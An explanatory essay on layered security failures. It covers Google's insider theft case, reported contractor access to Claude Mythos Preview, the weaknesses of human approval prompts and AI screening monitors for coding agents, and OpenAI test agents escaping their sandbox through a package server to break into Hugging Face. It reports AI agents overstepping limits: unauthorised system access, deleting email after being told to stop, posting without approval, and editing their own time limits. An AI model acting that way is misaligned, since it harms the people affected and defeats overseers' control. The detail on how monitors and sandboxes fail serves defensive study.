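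Defenses that work even when no one spots the deception are better still. After the XZ attack, Arch Linux and the Haiku operating system switched to building from the public source code instead of the maintainer's packages, so the code people can read is closer to the code they run. Requiring two maintainers to approve each release would have helped XZ less than one might expect, because the only other maintainer was Collin, and he would have had little reason to inspect the test files where part of the back door was hidden.

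AISI is building live monitoring and tighter limits on internet access. It now says that test environments must prevent harm "regardless of whether [the models] behave as expected" (AISI (2026)). The Hacker News reports that AISI expects the monitoring to be difficult, because permitted and forbidden actions in a hacking test both look like hacking. Limiting where agents can connect is simpler, but they download some of their tools from the internet, so the limits would have to let them fetch a file from a site like GitHub without letting them open an account there.

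## Insiders and contractors: Google's chip secrets and Claude Mythos Preview

The XZ attacker did two years of useful work to get the access needed to plant the back door. An insider has such access from the start because the job requires it. Google gave one of its engineers access to confidential chip designs, and he copied thousands of pages before the company found out. A worker at an Anthropic contractor reportedly helped an online group gain access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had restricted because of its hacking ability.

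### What Linwei Ding copied

Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in May 2019 and worked on software for the data centres where it trains AI models. On 21 May 2022 he began uploading confidential documents to a personal account. By about April 2023 he had taken more than two thousand pages containing trade secrets, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The pages covered Google's own AI chips, its systems built on graphics processors, the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer, and a network card that carries data between them. The charges did not involve model weights, but Google uses these machines to produce them.

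Published counts of the files differ, partly because prosecutors kept raising theirs. The Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft* (March 2024) gives more than 500 files, and its *Superseding Indictment Charges Chinese National in Relation to Alleged Plan* (February 2025) gives more than 1,000. Courthouse News' *Former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese companies* reports that the government's final total was 1,255 documents, or about 14,000 pages, and that the government said 105 of the documents contained trade secrets.

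In June 2022 a Chinese start-up offered Ding the job of chief technology officer, and by the end of May 2023 he had founded his own company, Zhisuan, according to the Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024). He did not tell Google about either. The Wire China, a news magazine that covered the trial, reports that he applied to a Beijing start-up programme with a reference from a Google vice-president he had never met. Prosecutors said Ding had set up the vice-president's email address himself. On 24 November 2023 he told investors from a stage in Beijing that he was one of fewer than ten people in the world who could build a computing platform on Google's scale.

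### The upload monitor and the badge

According to the indictment, Google's layers of security included guards, cameras, badge-controlled doors, two-factor logins and a program that monitored certain files leaving the network. Google also limited network access for employees travelling in China, but it told employees to report their own remote work abroad, which a dishonest employee won't do.

The monitoring program did not flag Ding's copying. Matt Linton, of Google's security team, testified that the copies had lost the context the program relied on, such as a document's author and the folder it came from. Google had a record of each upload, but nothing in the file identified it as confidential. The program therefore depended on people leaving these identifiers in place when they moved a document, which a careless employee who sends a file to the wrong account is much more likely to do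 than a thief.

Ding may not have been trying to evade the monitoring program. The Justice Department says his method helped him avoid detection, and it clearly did. But according to The Wire China, he had taken copious notes on his work since his first day at Google, three years before the first upload, and his lawyers said the documents were notes of this kind. If he got past the program out of habit, any colleague with the same habit could have done so, which would be a worse problem for Google than one employee evading it deliberately.

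The volume of data made detection harder. Google's software for tracking uploads and downloads records about six million events a day. If each of Ding's 1,255 documents counts as one event, they made up about one in 1.7 million of a year's total. Suppose a much better monitor caught every one of them and raised a false alarm on only one harmless event in ten thousand. It would still produce about 600 false alarms a day, compared with an average of three or four true ones. Analysts would read about 175 alerts for each one that mattered, and they would need other evidence to decide which employees to look at first.

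On 4, 6 and 8 December 2023, another employee scanned Ding's badge at his Google building while he was in China, according to the indictment as quoted in Law360's *Ex-Google Software Engineer Stole AI Secrets, Feds Say*. The employee was his intern, who testified that Ding hadn't told her he was raising money for a company. She also said that employees often scanned badges for one another after Google introduced a return-to-office policy in 2023.

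A scanner identifies a badge rather than the person holding it, so Google was relying on its employees to carry their own. By using badge scans to track attendance, the office policy gave honest people a reason to have colleagues scan their badges for them. Someone who does a colleague this favour thinks of it as helping with attendance and doesn't feel like an accomplice.

Google had a check for this. It kept badge scans and network addresses in one database, and according to the indictment, its security team would get an alert if an employee's badge and login appeared in different places. Ding's laptop address should have shown that he was in China, but The Wire China reports that Google failed to flag the mismatch. The indictment cites the alert as an example of Google's good security and describes the badge scans that should have set it off, but doesn't mention whether they did. One guess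 is that mismatches had become so common that nobody took them seriously.

In theory, the upload monitor and the badge check worked well together because they used different information. A stranger who slipped through a door would be no more likely to get files past the monitor. An insider makes the two checks less independent, because the same employee can try to get around both and has months to learn which checks exist.

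### A promise to delete the files

On 2 December 2023 Ding uploaded 66 more files, this time to another personal account, and Google noticed. Some of the files contained information about Google employees, so the security team suspected that he was about to leave and recruit his colleagues.

An investigator, Bradley Fuller, interviewed Ding by video on 8 December, at nine in the morning in California and one in the morning in China. Fuller testified that the room was very dark and that Ding did not seem to be in the office. This was one of the days on which the intern scanned Ding's badge, so the door record contradicted Fuller's impression, but apparently nobody compared the two.

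Ding said he had uploaded the files as evidence of his own work and had no intention of leaving. He signed a statement that he had permanently deleted all copies of non-public information, and Fuller closed the case. Google's logs already showed the uploads that had begun in May 2022, but the investigation did not go beyond the 66 files that had prompted it. The Department of Justice says Ding downloaded the stolen trade secrets to his own computer later that month, less than two weeks before he resigned.

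A signed promise is a sensible way to deal with an honest employee who has been careless, and it may help the employer in court, but it doesn't protect against an employee who lies. The interview should have been a check on the earlier layers, but Fuller's main source of information was the man he was investigating.

Ding resigned on 26 December, contradicting what he had told Fuller 18 days earlier. A tip from outside the company about his presentation in Beijing finally exposed him. According to The Wire China, the sender is unknown. Google suspended his access about an hour later, searched his network history and the security video, and found the old uploads and the borrowed badge. The FBI searched his home on 6 January 2024, the day before his one-way flight to Beijing.

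Nicholas Eftimiades, a former defence official who tracks Chinese espionage cases, told The Wire China that Google's work against insider threats "was horrific". That is hard to dispute. Google's logs were good enough to reconstruct 19 months of Ding's activity and help convict him, but logs can't protect anything until somebody reads them, and nobody had a strong reason to read Ding's until a stranger gave them one.

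### Were they secrets?

Under American law, information is a trade secret only if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. Ding's lawyers argued that Google hadn't. They said more than 160,000 employees and contractors could open many of the documents (Bloomberg, *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm*, 2026). In its closing argument, the defence said that some documents carried no confidentiality notice and that Google had published some of the information in patents (Bloomberg, *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent*, 2026). A defence lawyer also told the jury that a picture of a cartoon was marked "Confidential" (Bloomberg, *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial*, 2026).

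The lawyers also said that the documents were worth little by themselves, like one piece of a complicated puzzle, and that Ding had never used, transferred or tried to sell them. A defence expert found it implausible that anyone could rebuild Google's system from them. Prosecutors replied that the documents would let Ding "skip huge parts of the design process".

The jury took about three hours to convict Ding on all 14 counts on 29 January 2026. Judge Vince Chhabria later refused an acquittal or a new trial on the trade-secret counts. He found "overwhelming evidence" that Ding meant to benefit himself and his company, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026).

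The defence's argument failed in court, but it is a decent criticism of Google's security. If each person who can open a document independently has a one in 100,000 chance of stealing it in a given year, the annual chance of a theft is about 80% with 160,000 people and about 1% with 1,000. The indictment says Google restricted the trade secrets to employees whose work related to them. If the defence's figure is right, that restriction was very loose for many of the documents. Google had reasons to be open, since engineers work faster when they can read each other's designs, but it then had to rely on the honesty of a very large number of people.

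Bad labelling also weakens machines. A program that searches for documents marked confidential will guard the cartoon and ignore an unmarked chip design.

### The espionage counts and the sentence

On 20 August 2026 Chhabria threw out all seven espionage convictions and left the seven for trade-secret theft in place, as Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports. The espionage charges required proof that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government. Prosecutors had evidence that he courted state-controlled organisations in autumn 2023, but he had finished copying the trade secrets by then. At a hearing in June, the judge said it was very hard to infer what Ding intended in April from what he did in September or October, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in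 ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*.

On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. Ding must also pay a fine and more than $189,000 in restitution. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports a fine of $25,000, but *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) reports $2,500. Ding's lawyers had asked for three months of home confinement.

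At the sentencing, Chhabria called the theft a "systematic, brazen effort". Twelve days earlier, he had ruled that the evidence showed it to be "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. The earlier description is more worrying for Google, because it means a disorganised thief went undetected for 19 months and then gave himself away with a promotional presentation on stage, which a professional spy would have avoided.

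### The reported access to Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, according to VPNCentral's *Unauthorized users reportedly accessed Anthropic’s restricted Mythos cyber model through vendor environment*. The company said the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. It therefore offered the model only to companies such as Apple, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, and to about 40 other organisations, so that they could secure their own systems.

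Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had accessed the model on the day of the announcement and used it regularly since.

None of the reports suggests that the group copied the model's weights. Its members could reportedly send requests to a model that stayed on computers they did not control, so closing the right account would shut them out. Someone would have to identify that account first, though, and the group reportedly still had access when the story came out. Google, by contrast, cannot cut off Ding's access to documents he has already copied.

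Read strictly, Anthropic's statement confirms an investigation but not that anyone gained access. In the statement, quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026), the company said it was investigating "a report claiming unauthorized access" through the computing environment of one of its outside suppliers. It said it had no indication that the activity had gone beyond that supplier or affected its own systems. CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model* carries much the same statement.

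The rest comes from one unnamed person, who supported the story with screenshots and a live demonstration. The demonstration is good evidence that somebody in the group could use the model, but much weaker evidence of how they got in or of the person's further claim that the group could reach other unreleased Anthropic models. Anthropic does not appear to have published the result of its investigation, so this person's account of the events is still essentially the only one.

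### A login, an address and an old leak

According to that account, a member of the forum worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. SiliconANGLE writes that the group used this person's credentials. Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* quotes Bloomberg's reference to "access the person had as a worker at a third-party contractor", so the person was an insider in both versions.

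To find the model, the group made what Bloomberg called an "educated guess" at its online address, based on how Anthropic had named other models' addresses, according to Hackread's *Discord-Linked Group Accessed Anthropic’s Claude Mythos AI in Vendor Breach*. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) adds in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* that the group learned about Anthropic's past practices from data that hackers had stolen from Mercor, a start-up that recruits people to help train AI.

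Mercor had itself been breached through a supplier. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* traces the breach to LiteLLM, an open-source tool that a group called TeamPCP had compromised. A different group, Lapsus$, then used the compromised tool to get into Mercor and allegedly took about four terabytes of data. Whoever tampered with LiteLLM probably wasn't planning for hobbyists to try out an Anthropic model, but each group left behind something that the next one used.

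A guessable address is a poor safeguard, and Anthropic probably never meant it as one, since the login was supposed to keep strangers out. But the group had to guess where the model was, which suggests that nobody had assigned Mythos to this contractor's worker. If so, the system checked that the login was valid but not whether its owner had permission to use Mythos, so the unpublished address was the only obstacle left. A long random address would have prevented the guess, but requiring separate permission for each person and model would have been better because it still works after the address leaks.

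In Reason's Swiss cheese model, the holes have to line up at the same moment. Stolen information removes that requirement because it stays useful until someone makes it obsolete, which is why RSA had to replace tokens. Anthropic could have changed its naming pattern much more cheaply, provided it knew the pattern was in the stolen data.

The group reportedly avoided hacking tasks and asked the model for things like simple websites, so that Anthropic would not notice. With only about fifty approved organisations, it should have been easier to watch for unexpected users than for dangerous requests, since a program can compare a name with a list without judging what the person wants. Still, requests from a contractor's account in a contractor's environment may have looked like ordinary testing, much as Ding's uploads looked like ordinary notes.

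David Lindner, security chief at the software company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak "was bound to happen", because thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access. He is probably right, for the same reason that Google was likely to lose documents that so many people could open. But the reported leak came through one of Anthropic's own contractors, so a shorter list of customers would not have stopped it. Lindner also said that China must already have got in, but his only evidence was how easily a forum had done it.

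### Who could have put the pieces together

Google had every record it needed to catch Ding, but people and programs dealt with his uploads, badge scans, network addresses and interview separately. A company can fix this on its own, for example by requiring anyone who investigates one suspicious upload to look at all of that employee's uploads, and to repeat the search when the employee resigns. RAND, an American research organisation, includes programmes against insider threats in its proposed security levels for model weights.

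Closer monitoring takes analysts' time and can also lead to discrimination. The US government ended its China Initiative in 2022 after rights groups criticized a series of mostly failed prosecutions of academics of Chinese origin. A company that reacted to Ding's case by suspecting its Chinese employees would treat many honest people badly and miss thieves from elsewhere. Comparing every employee's badge scans with their logins is fairer and would probably have caught Ding.

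If the account of the Mythos access is right, no single company could easily have worked out what was happening. LiteLLM's developers could discover that somebody had tampered with their program, but not what a thief would take from Mercor. Mercor could work out which files it had lost, but might not realize that a few web addresses among them mattered. The contractor knew whom it employed, and Anthropic could see requests arriving. To connect these facts, the companies would have had to tell each other about their failures quickly and in detail, which companies are reluctant to do, as RSA was in 2011.

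More suppliers also mean more chances of a breach, and a company can't inspect all the software that its suppliers' suppliers use. But it can decide how much each supplier can access, and change whatever a supplier leaks.

A supplier can also cause security problems when nobody steals anything. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real companies' systems during hacking tests. The same outside partner had built all four tests. The models were told they were in a simulation with no internet connection, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. It missed the fourth, from January 2026, until August, when it was collecting transcripts to share with METR, an organisation that evaluates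 AI models. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

That was a common cause of failure, since one supplier's mistake undermined every test that relied on that supplier. Anthropic could have caught the mistake in a minute, without taking the supplier's word, by trying to load a public web page from inside the test environment.

Customers can also put pressure on suppliers. Meta paused its contracts with Mercor after the breach, which gives other suppliers a good reason to improve their security, but also a reason to say as little as possible when something goes wrong.

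## People who approve the actions of AI agents

An AI agent works with access that somebody else has given it. A programmer who runs an agent on their own computer usually lets it read files, run commands and use some of their logins. The most common safeguard is for the agent to stop and ask for approval before a risky step. The programmer then has to judge whether the step is safe, usually with no security training and with other work to do.

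### What the approver sees

Suppose a programmer asks an agent to fix a bug. The agent reads some files, works out that it needs to run a command, and pauses. The screen shows the command with buttons to allow or refuse it, and often a third to allow similar commands from then on. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* lists five roles a user can play, from operator to observer, and calls the programmer's role in this kind of exchange the approver.

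An approver can read a whole command and still not know what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run a set-up script. The request looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run. User review contributed to the problem in 105 of the study's 290 reports. In 80 of these, the tool had approved the action automatically, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative (a few reports involved both).

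In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) draw on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory to argue that an overseer must know what the agent can and can't do, see what it is doing, be able to change its behaviour, and be able to step in before the damage is done. A permission prompt mostly provides the last of these, which is little use to someone who can't tell when to refuse. At Bybit, for example, one false page misled all three approvers. Passi and Singh add that a very reliable agent can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one, because people become complacent.

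### How often people say yes

People who use Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve nearly everything it asks to do. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* puts the share at 93%, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts it at 97%. By June 2026, about half of the active users of the command-line version had also written a standing rule that allows some commands without a prompt, and nearly all of those rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts switched off.

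Experienced users ask for even fewer prompts. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while people who have completed 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns in which the user interrupts the agent rises from 5% to about 9%. Anthropic thinks experienced users have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in when needed, but The Decoder wrote that they don't intervene much more often. Users most often interrupted to supply technical context or corrections, or because the agent was slow or doing too much, so a higher interruption rate is weak evidence that anybody is watching for danger.

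A high approval rate is weak evidence that a reviewer is careless, because most requests are harmless. In Anthropic's sample of nearly a million agent actions, only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. If an agent made 1,000 requests and two were harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve the other 998, or 99.8%.

Now take two imperfect reviewers. One approves 93% of requests without reading any, which amounts to refusing 70 at random. The other reads a random tenth with care, refuses only what is harmful, and approves the remaining 900 unread. On average they do this well:

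| Reviewer | Requests approved | Harmful requests stopped (of 2) | Harmless requests refused (of 998) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses 7% at random | 93% | 0.14 | about 70 |
| Reads a random tenth with care | 99.98% | 0.2 | 0 |
| Reads everything with care | 99.8% | 2 | 0 |

The reviewer who reads a tenth of the requests approves a larger share of them than the reviewer who reads nothing, but is slightly better at stopping harmful ones. Neither does this well: both harmful requests get past the reviewer who reads a tenth 81% of the time, and past the one who reads nothing 86% of the time. If somebody could sort the requests so that both harmful ones were in the tenth that gets read, the same amount of reading would stop both.

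Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. Most of those refusals are probably about taste or method rather than safety, but they show that people will read a question if they understand it and care about the answer.

### Slipping in a dangerous command

Researchers can directly test whether approvers are paying attention by giving them something they should refuse. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. They refused the command 143 times, or 13.6% of the time.

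Approvers also refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This is habituation, in which people pay less attention to a signal the more often they see it. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research that found the same effect with repeated warnings, and research showing that people monitor automation less closely when they are busy with other tasks. Both effects usually apply to approvers at the same time.

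The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a programmer whose own files are at risk. But people usually take more care when they know they are being evaluated. The result also suited Anthropic, which was using it to justify a new default setting. Even so, real users would have to do several times better than the testers before the prompts became a reliable safeguard.

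Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested 113 people from outside the software industry. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group of 34 people had to decide on every action, and they approved 40% of the overreaching ones. They did distinguish between these actions, approving an unrequested phone call to the airport 88% of the time but a public post announcing that the user was travelling only 21% of the time. Some of the approvals may have been reasonable, since many travellers would welcome the phone call.

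Approvers who do check may check the wrong thing. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), an experiment with 36 participants, people ran tests and inspected the agents' output but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their success at finding defects varied a lot from task to task, but their confidence hardly changed. This is one form of over-reliance on automation. Wu and colleagues cite an experiment that shows another. People with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than people without one and were more likely to think it was secure.

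Carelessness doesn't seem to fully explain these problems, so hiring careful people may not solve them. Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one kind of action without close review. Among those who carefully review most or all of the code that agents write, the figure was 61%, and the difference between them and the other developers could easily be due to chance. A developer can read every line of code an agent writes and still pay little attention to the commands it runs.

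Knowing about the danger didn't seem to make developers more careful. Of the developers who were aware of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of the others. Heavy users may both hear of more incidents and approve more requests, but the gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The survey relies on self-reports and its sample doesn't represent developers in general, but it gives little support to the idea that frightening people will make them read approval prompts.

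### Ten emails to 19,789 hospital staff

Employers mostly respond to human weakness with training. The best test of training is a trial presented in 2025, which involved email rather than agents. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, by Ho, Mirian and colleagues, analysed eight months of simulated phishing of 19,789 employees at UC San Diego Health, a large medical centre. Phishing emails try to trick people into clicking a link or giving up a password.

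The health system divided its staff at random into five groups of roughly 3,950. Each month every employee received one fake phishing email from a set of ten. In the control group, anyone who clicked the link saw an ordinary error page. Those who clicked in the other four groups saw a training page, which gave either general advice or advice about that email, as either plain text or an interactive exercise.

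On average, the trained groups clicked on phishing links only 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group. The choice of email mattered far more. Only 1.8% of recipients fell for a message about an Outlook password, while 30.8% fell for one about the vacation policy. By the end of the eight months, 56% of the staff had clicked at least once, including hundreds who clicked on the eighth email after avoiding the first seven.

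A drop of 1.7 percentage points offers very little protection against an intruder who needs only one click. Suppose an intruder emails 50 people, and the email gets clicks from 10% of untrained staff and 8.3% of trained staff. The chance that at least one person clicks is 99.5% without training and 98.7% with it.

One reason for the small effect is that people completed only 24% of the training sessions, and over half ended within ten seconds. Staff who finished an interactive session were 19% less likely to fall for a later phishing email than those who started one and gave up, though people who finish training may already be more careful. Employees also had to take an annual security course from KnowBe4, the company Sjouwerman founded. Ho and colleagues found no significant relationship between how recently employees had taken that course and how often they clicked.

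The trial did not test permission prompts, and better training might have a larger effect. But the employees in the trial faced one test a month, while a programmer using an agent may face dozens of requests a day, so habituation is likely to be a bigger obstacle for approvers.

### An answer on a forum at Meta

An agent can also cause harm through a person who follows its advice. In March 2026 an employee at Meta posted a technical question on an internal forum. According to The Information, which saw an incident report, an engineer used an in-house agent to analyse the question, and the agent posted a reply without the engineer's approval. An employee followed the agent's advice, which was wrong, and this exposed large amounts of company and user data to engineers who were not authorised to see it. The exposure lasted almost two hours according to Futurism's *Rogue AI Agent Triggers Emergency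 at Meta*, and over two hours according to ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent*. Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating and said that "no user data was mishandled".

A Meta spokesperson, quoted in NDTV's *Rogue AI Agent At Meta Exposes Sensitive Data*, stressed that the agent had only answered a question and that the employee knew it was a bot. According to the spokesperson, the exposure would have been avoided if the engineer had "known better, or did other checks". That is true but somewhat unfair to the engineer, because one person acting on bad advice should not be able to expose sensitive data to unauthorized colleagues, and Meta's access controls evidently allowed this. Passi and Singh borrow the term "moral crumple zone" for people in this position, who can more easily take the blame for a failure than prevent it.

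An approval prompt might not have prevented the incident at Meta, because the agent posted a message on a forum and a person took the dangerous step later. To refuse the post, the engineer who ran the agent would have had to spot a mistake in the answer to somebody else's question. A program that screened the agent's actions would have been checking a forum message, which is among the least harmful actions an agent can take.

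### Fewer and better questions

If people stop reading after fifty prompts, an obvious remedy is to show them fewer prompts with more information in each. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that prompts should show whether an action can be undone. Approvers could then think harder about a deletion with no backup than about an edit they can reverse in a second. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65% of developers wanted an agent to check with them before it changed critical, production or security-sensitive code. Developers who inspected the exact changes to a file were also less likely to approve several of the riskier kinds of action without scrutiny, perhaps because they had something concrete to look at.

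Asking people to approve a whole plan would further reduce the number of questions, and the 39% rejection rate suggests they would consider the plan before answering. But a plan covers only what the agent expects to do. *Let the Agent Do It?* points out that an agent can stay within its permissions and still go beyond what the user intended.

Fewer prompts also don't guarantee better decisions. Another group in Yan's experiment began by setting rules for four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. For each kind, they could tell the assistant to go ahead, to ask, or never to do it. This cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9. But people chose "ask" for 81% of their rules, and approved 67% of the overreaching actions they were asked about. Overall, the share of overreaching actions they blocked was about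 20 percentage points lower than in the group that decided on every action.

The cause is unclear, but people who had written rules may have felt that they had already dealt with the risk. The experiment was small, and Yan assigned the last participants to the rules group without randomising, so the exact size of the gap may be unreliable. The result is still a reason not to judge a permission system by how rarely it interrupts people.

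### Limits that need no question

A software-enforced limit works as well on the hundredth request as on the first. A sandbox can confine an agent to one folder, and a fixed rule can block it from sending secrets to an outside address, no matter who approves the action.

An agent can ignore an instruction to ask before acting. Early in 2026 Summer Yue, a safety and alignment director at Meta, told an agent to confirm with her before acting. It began deleting her email anyway and carried on when she told it to stop. A limit enforced by software also has to be out of the agent's reach. Passi and Singh describe an automated research system from the company Sakana AI that reached a time limit on its experiments and tried to edit the code that set it.

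People object to hard limits because they get in the way. Anthropic calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance, because somebody has to configure each new capability, and any task that needs the network breaks the isolation. Users who find the sandbox tiresome may then switch off all protection, much as a supplier may put an offline store of secrets back online to save time. People also dislike committing to limits in advance. Yan's participants chose "never" for only 16 of their 140 rules, although those 16 rules blocked 31 overreaching actions without needing anyone's attention.

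### A second model that screens requests

Several companies now use an AI model to approve agents' actions. In August 2026 Anthropic made its version, auto mode, the default in Claude Code for individual and team plans. Auto mode allows safe kinds of action, such as reading a file, without a check. Other actions go through a quick check that errs on the side of blocking, and a slower check reconsiders whatever the first one blocked. The screening model sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decision. This avoids one weakness of monitors that rely on an agent's written reasoning.

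Anthropic tested the two checks on 10,000 real actions from its own employees' sessions, and they wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. The checks missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had overreached, though with so few cases the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. At the measured rates, the checks would stop about 1.7 of the two harmful requests in the example of 1,000 and block four harmless ones. That is far better than either of the imperfect reviewers and worse than the perfect one. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reads every request, but such people seem to be rare.

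The study with 1,053 testers also gives a rare measurement of how a person and a machine fail together, because both judged the same commands. The screening model blocked 937 of them (89%). The testers refused 137 of those 937 (about 15%), but only 6 of the 116 that the model let through (about 5%). The commands that the model missed were therefore apparently harder for people too, as Eckhardt and Lee's theory would predict. Using both would have stopped 943 commands, six more than the model alone. Those six refusals are few and might depend on particular commands, but the results show no sign of the negative covariance that would make a person and a machine a good pair.

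Anthropic also commissioned a test with 72 prompt-injection scenarios and ten attempts at each. None succeeded against its newest models in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded against them with no screening at all, so there were almost no successful attacks for auto mode to prevent. The result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol is more informative. Attacks on it succeeded 19% of the time when it ran with full access and 5.8% of the time in its automatic-review mode.

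When a screening model blocks an action, the agent normally looks for another way to finish the task. The new way is often safer, but each harmful attempt gives the screening model another chance to miss. If it misses 17% of harmful attempts independently, the chance that at least one of three gets through is 1 − 0.83³, or about 43%. Auto mode therefore goes back to asking the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. The agent and the screening model may also make the same errors, especially when one company makes both.

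The remaining questions may at least be few enough for people to read. Cursor, whose coding tool has a similar screening model, says that about 7% of chats that use it are interrupted.

### What happens to a request nobody reads

A person who can read only some of the alerts leaves open what should happen to the others. Aljumaily, Abed and Alseelawi (2026), in *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense*, offer a mathematical model of this situation. It is theory, with illustrative numbers and no data from a real security team. Software raises alerts, a person with limited time reads some of them, and the system acts automatically on the ones nobody reads. The chance of stopping an attack is

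P × (rh + 1 − r)

In the model, the software flags 98.4% of attacks, and the person recognises a real attack 90% of the time. When the person reads 12% of the alerts, the system stops about 97% of attacks. When the person reads all of them, it stops only 88.5%, because the person can now dismiss any correct alert. But reading every alert also reduces the share of harmless events that the system acts on from 12.6% to 0.7%.

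Aljumaily and colleagues conclude that full human review is not the best arrangement for catching attacks. That conclusion depends entirely on the system blocking every request that nobody reads. If the approver instead clicks yes without reading, unread requests go through, and the chance of stopping an attack becomes P × r × h. With the same software and the same person reading 12% of requests, that chance falls from 97% to about 11%, and each additional request the person reads raises it.

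Whether the system blocks or allows actions that nobody has read matters a great deal, probably more than how hard people try to read them. But blocking by default also stops harmless actions, and a programmer who sees one in eight of these blocked will soon look for the setting that turns the safeguard off.

The model also keeps the reviewer's accuracy at 90% however many alerts arrive, which Aljumaily and colleagues list as a limitation. If accuracy were 13.6%, the rate Anthropic's testers achieved, a person who reviewed every alert and could overrule the software would reduce detection to about 13%. That estimate is probably too low, because people might take more care over an alert than over a routine prompt. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. If they see only those requests, they won't be tired from reviewing routine ones,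 but even early in a session Anthropic's testers caught only about one dangerous command in six.

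## The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026

Between late May and early July 2026, OpenAI staff saw several signs that AI agents were getting out of the environments where the company trained and tested them. Staff let a test continue after one alert. When a more serious one came, they paused testing, repaired the damage and started again two days later. From 11 to 13 July, agents in the restarted tests, without being told to, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for anyone to use.

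Much of the evidence comes from OpenAI, which published a 37-page technical report on 26 August and let three outside researchers work at its offices for six days. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) analysed about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work, relying heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that took part in the attack. OpenAI set the dates, agreed the questions with the researchers beforehand, and could remove non-public information. Commenters on the paper's LessWrong copy objected that an investigation on such terms isn't independent. The objection is fair, but Wijk and colleagues disclosed the terms, and one of their findings is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's own account.

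### The layers around the test

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks, to measure how well its models could find and use software flaws. Each agent worked in its own sandbox without direct internet access. To let agents install software, OpenAI gave them one permitted route, an internal server called Artifactory that fetched packages from the internet. Network controls were supposed to block every other way out, and a security tool monitored for suspicious activity. In its first public account, OpenAI (2026) called the environment "highly isolated".

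OpenAI deliberately left its misuse filters off, as the UK's AI Security Institute did for its own tests that month. A test of hacking ability with the filters on would mostly measure how well the filters work.

The tests also ran without monitoring, which is harder to justify than leaving off the filters. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company already had programs that read models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. They covered many of its training runs and most of its internal use of coding agents, but not these tests. Filters spoil the measurement because they change what a model can do, but OpenAI could have left them off and still run the monitors, since only watching a model does not affect the measurement.

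The package server was dangerous to depend on. It had internet access so that the agents wouldn't need any, but an agent that could control what the server fetched could reach the internet through it. All the agents in these tests also used the same server, and for a long time many of them shared one login. A weakness in the server could therefore break both the separation between agents and the internet and the separation between one agent and another, though the two look unrelated on a diagram.

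The agents also found several zero-days in the package server, and Willison (2026) notes that the manufacturer's next update credits OpenAI with finding eight flaws. On 9 July one agent broke out of its sandbox and tried to reach the internet, but the network controls blocked it. It then got out through the package server, for which OpenAI had made an exception to the controls.
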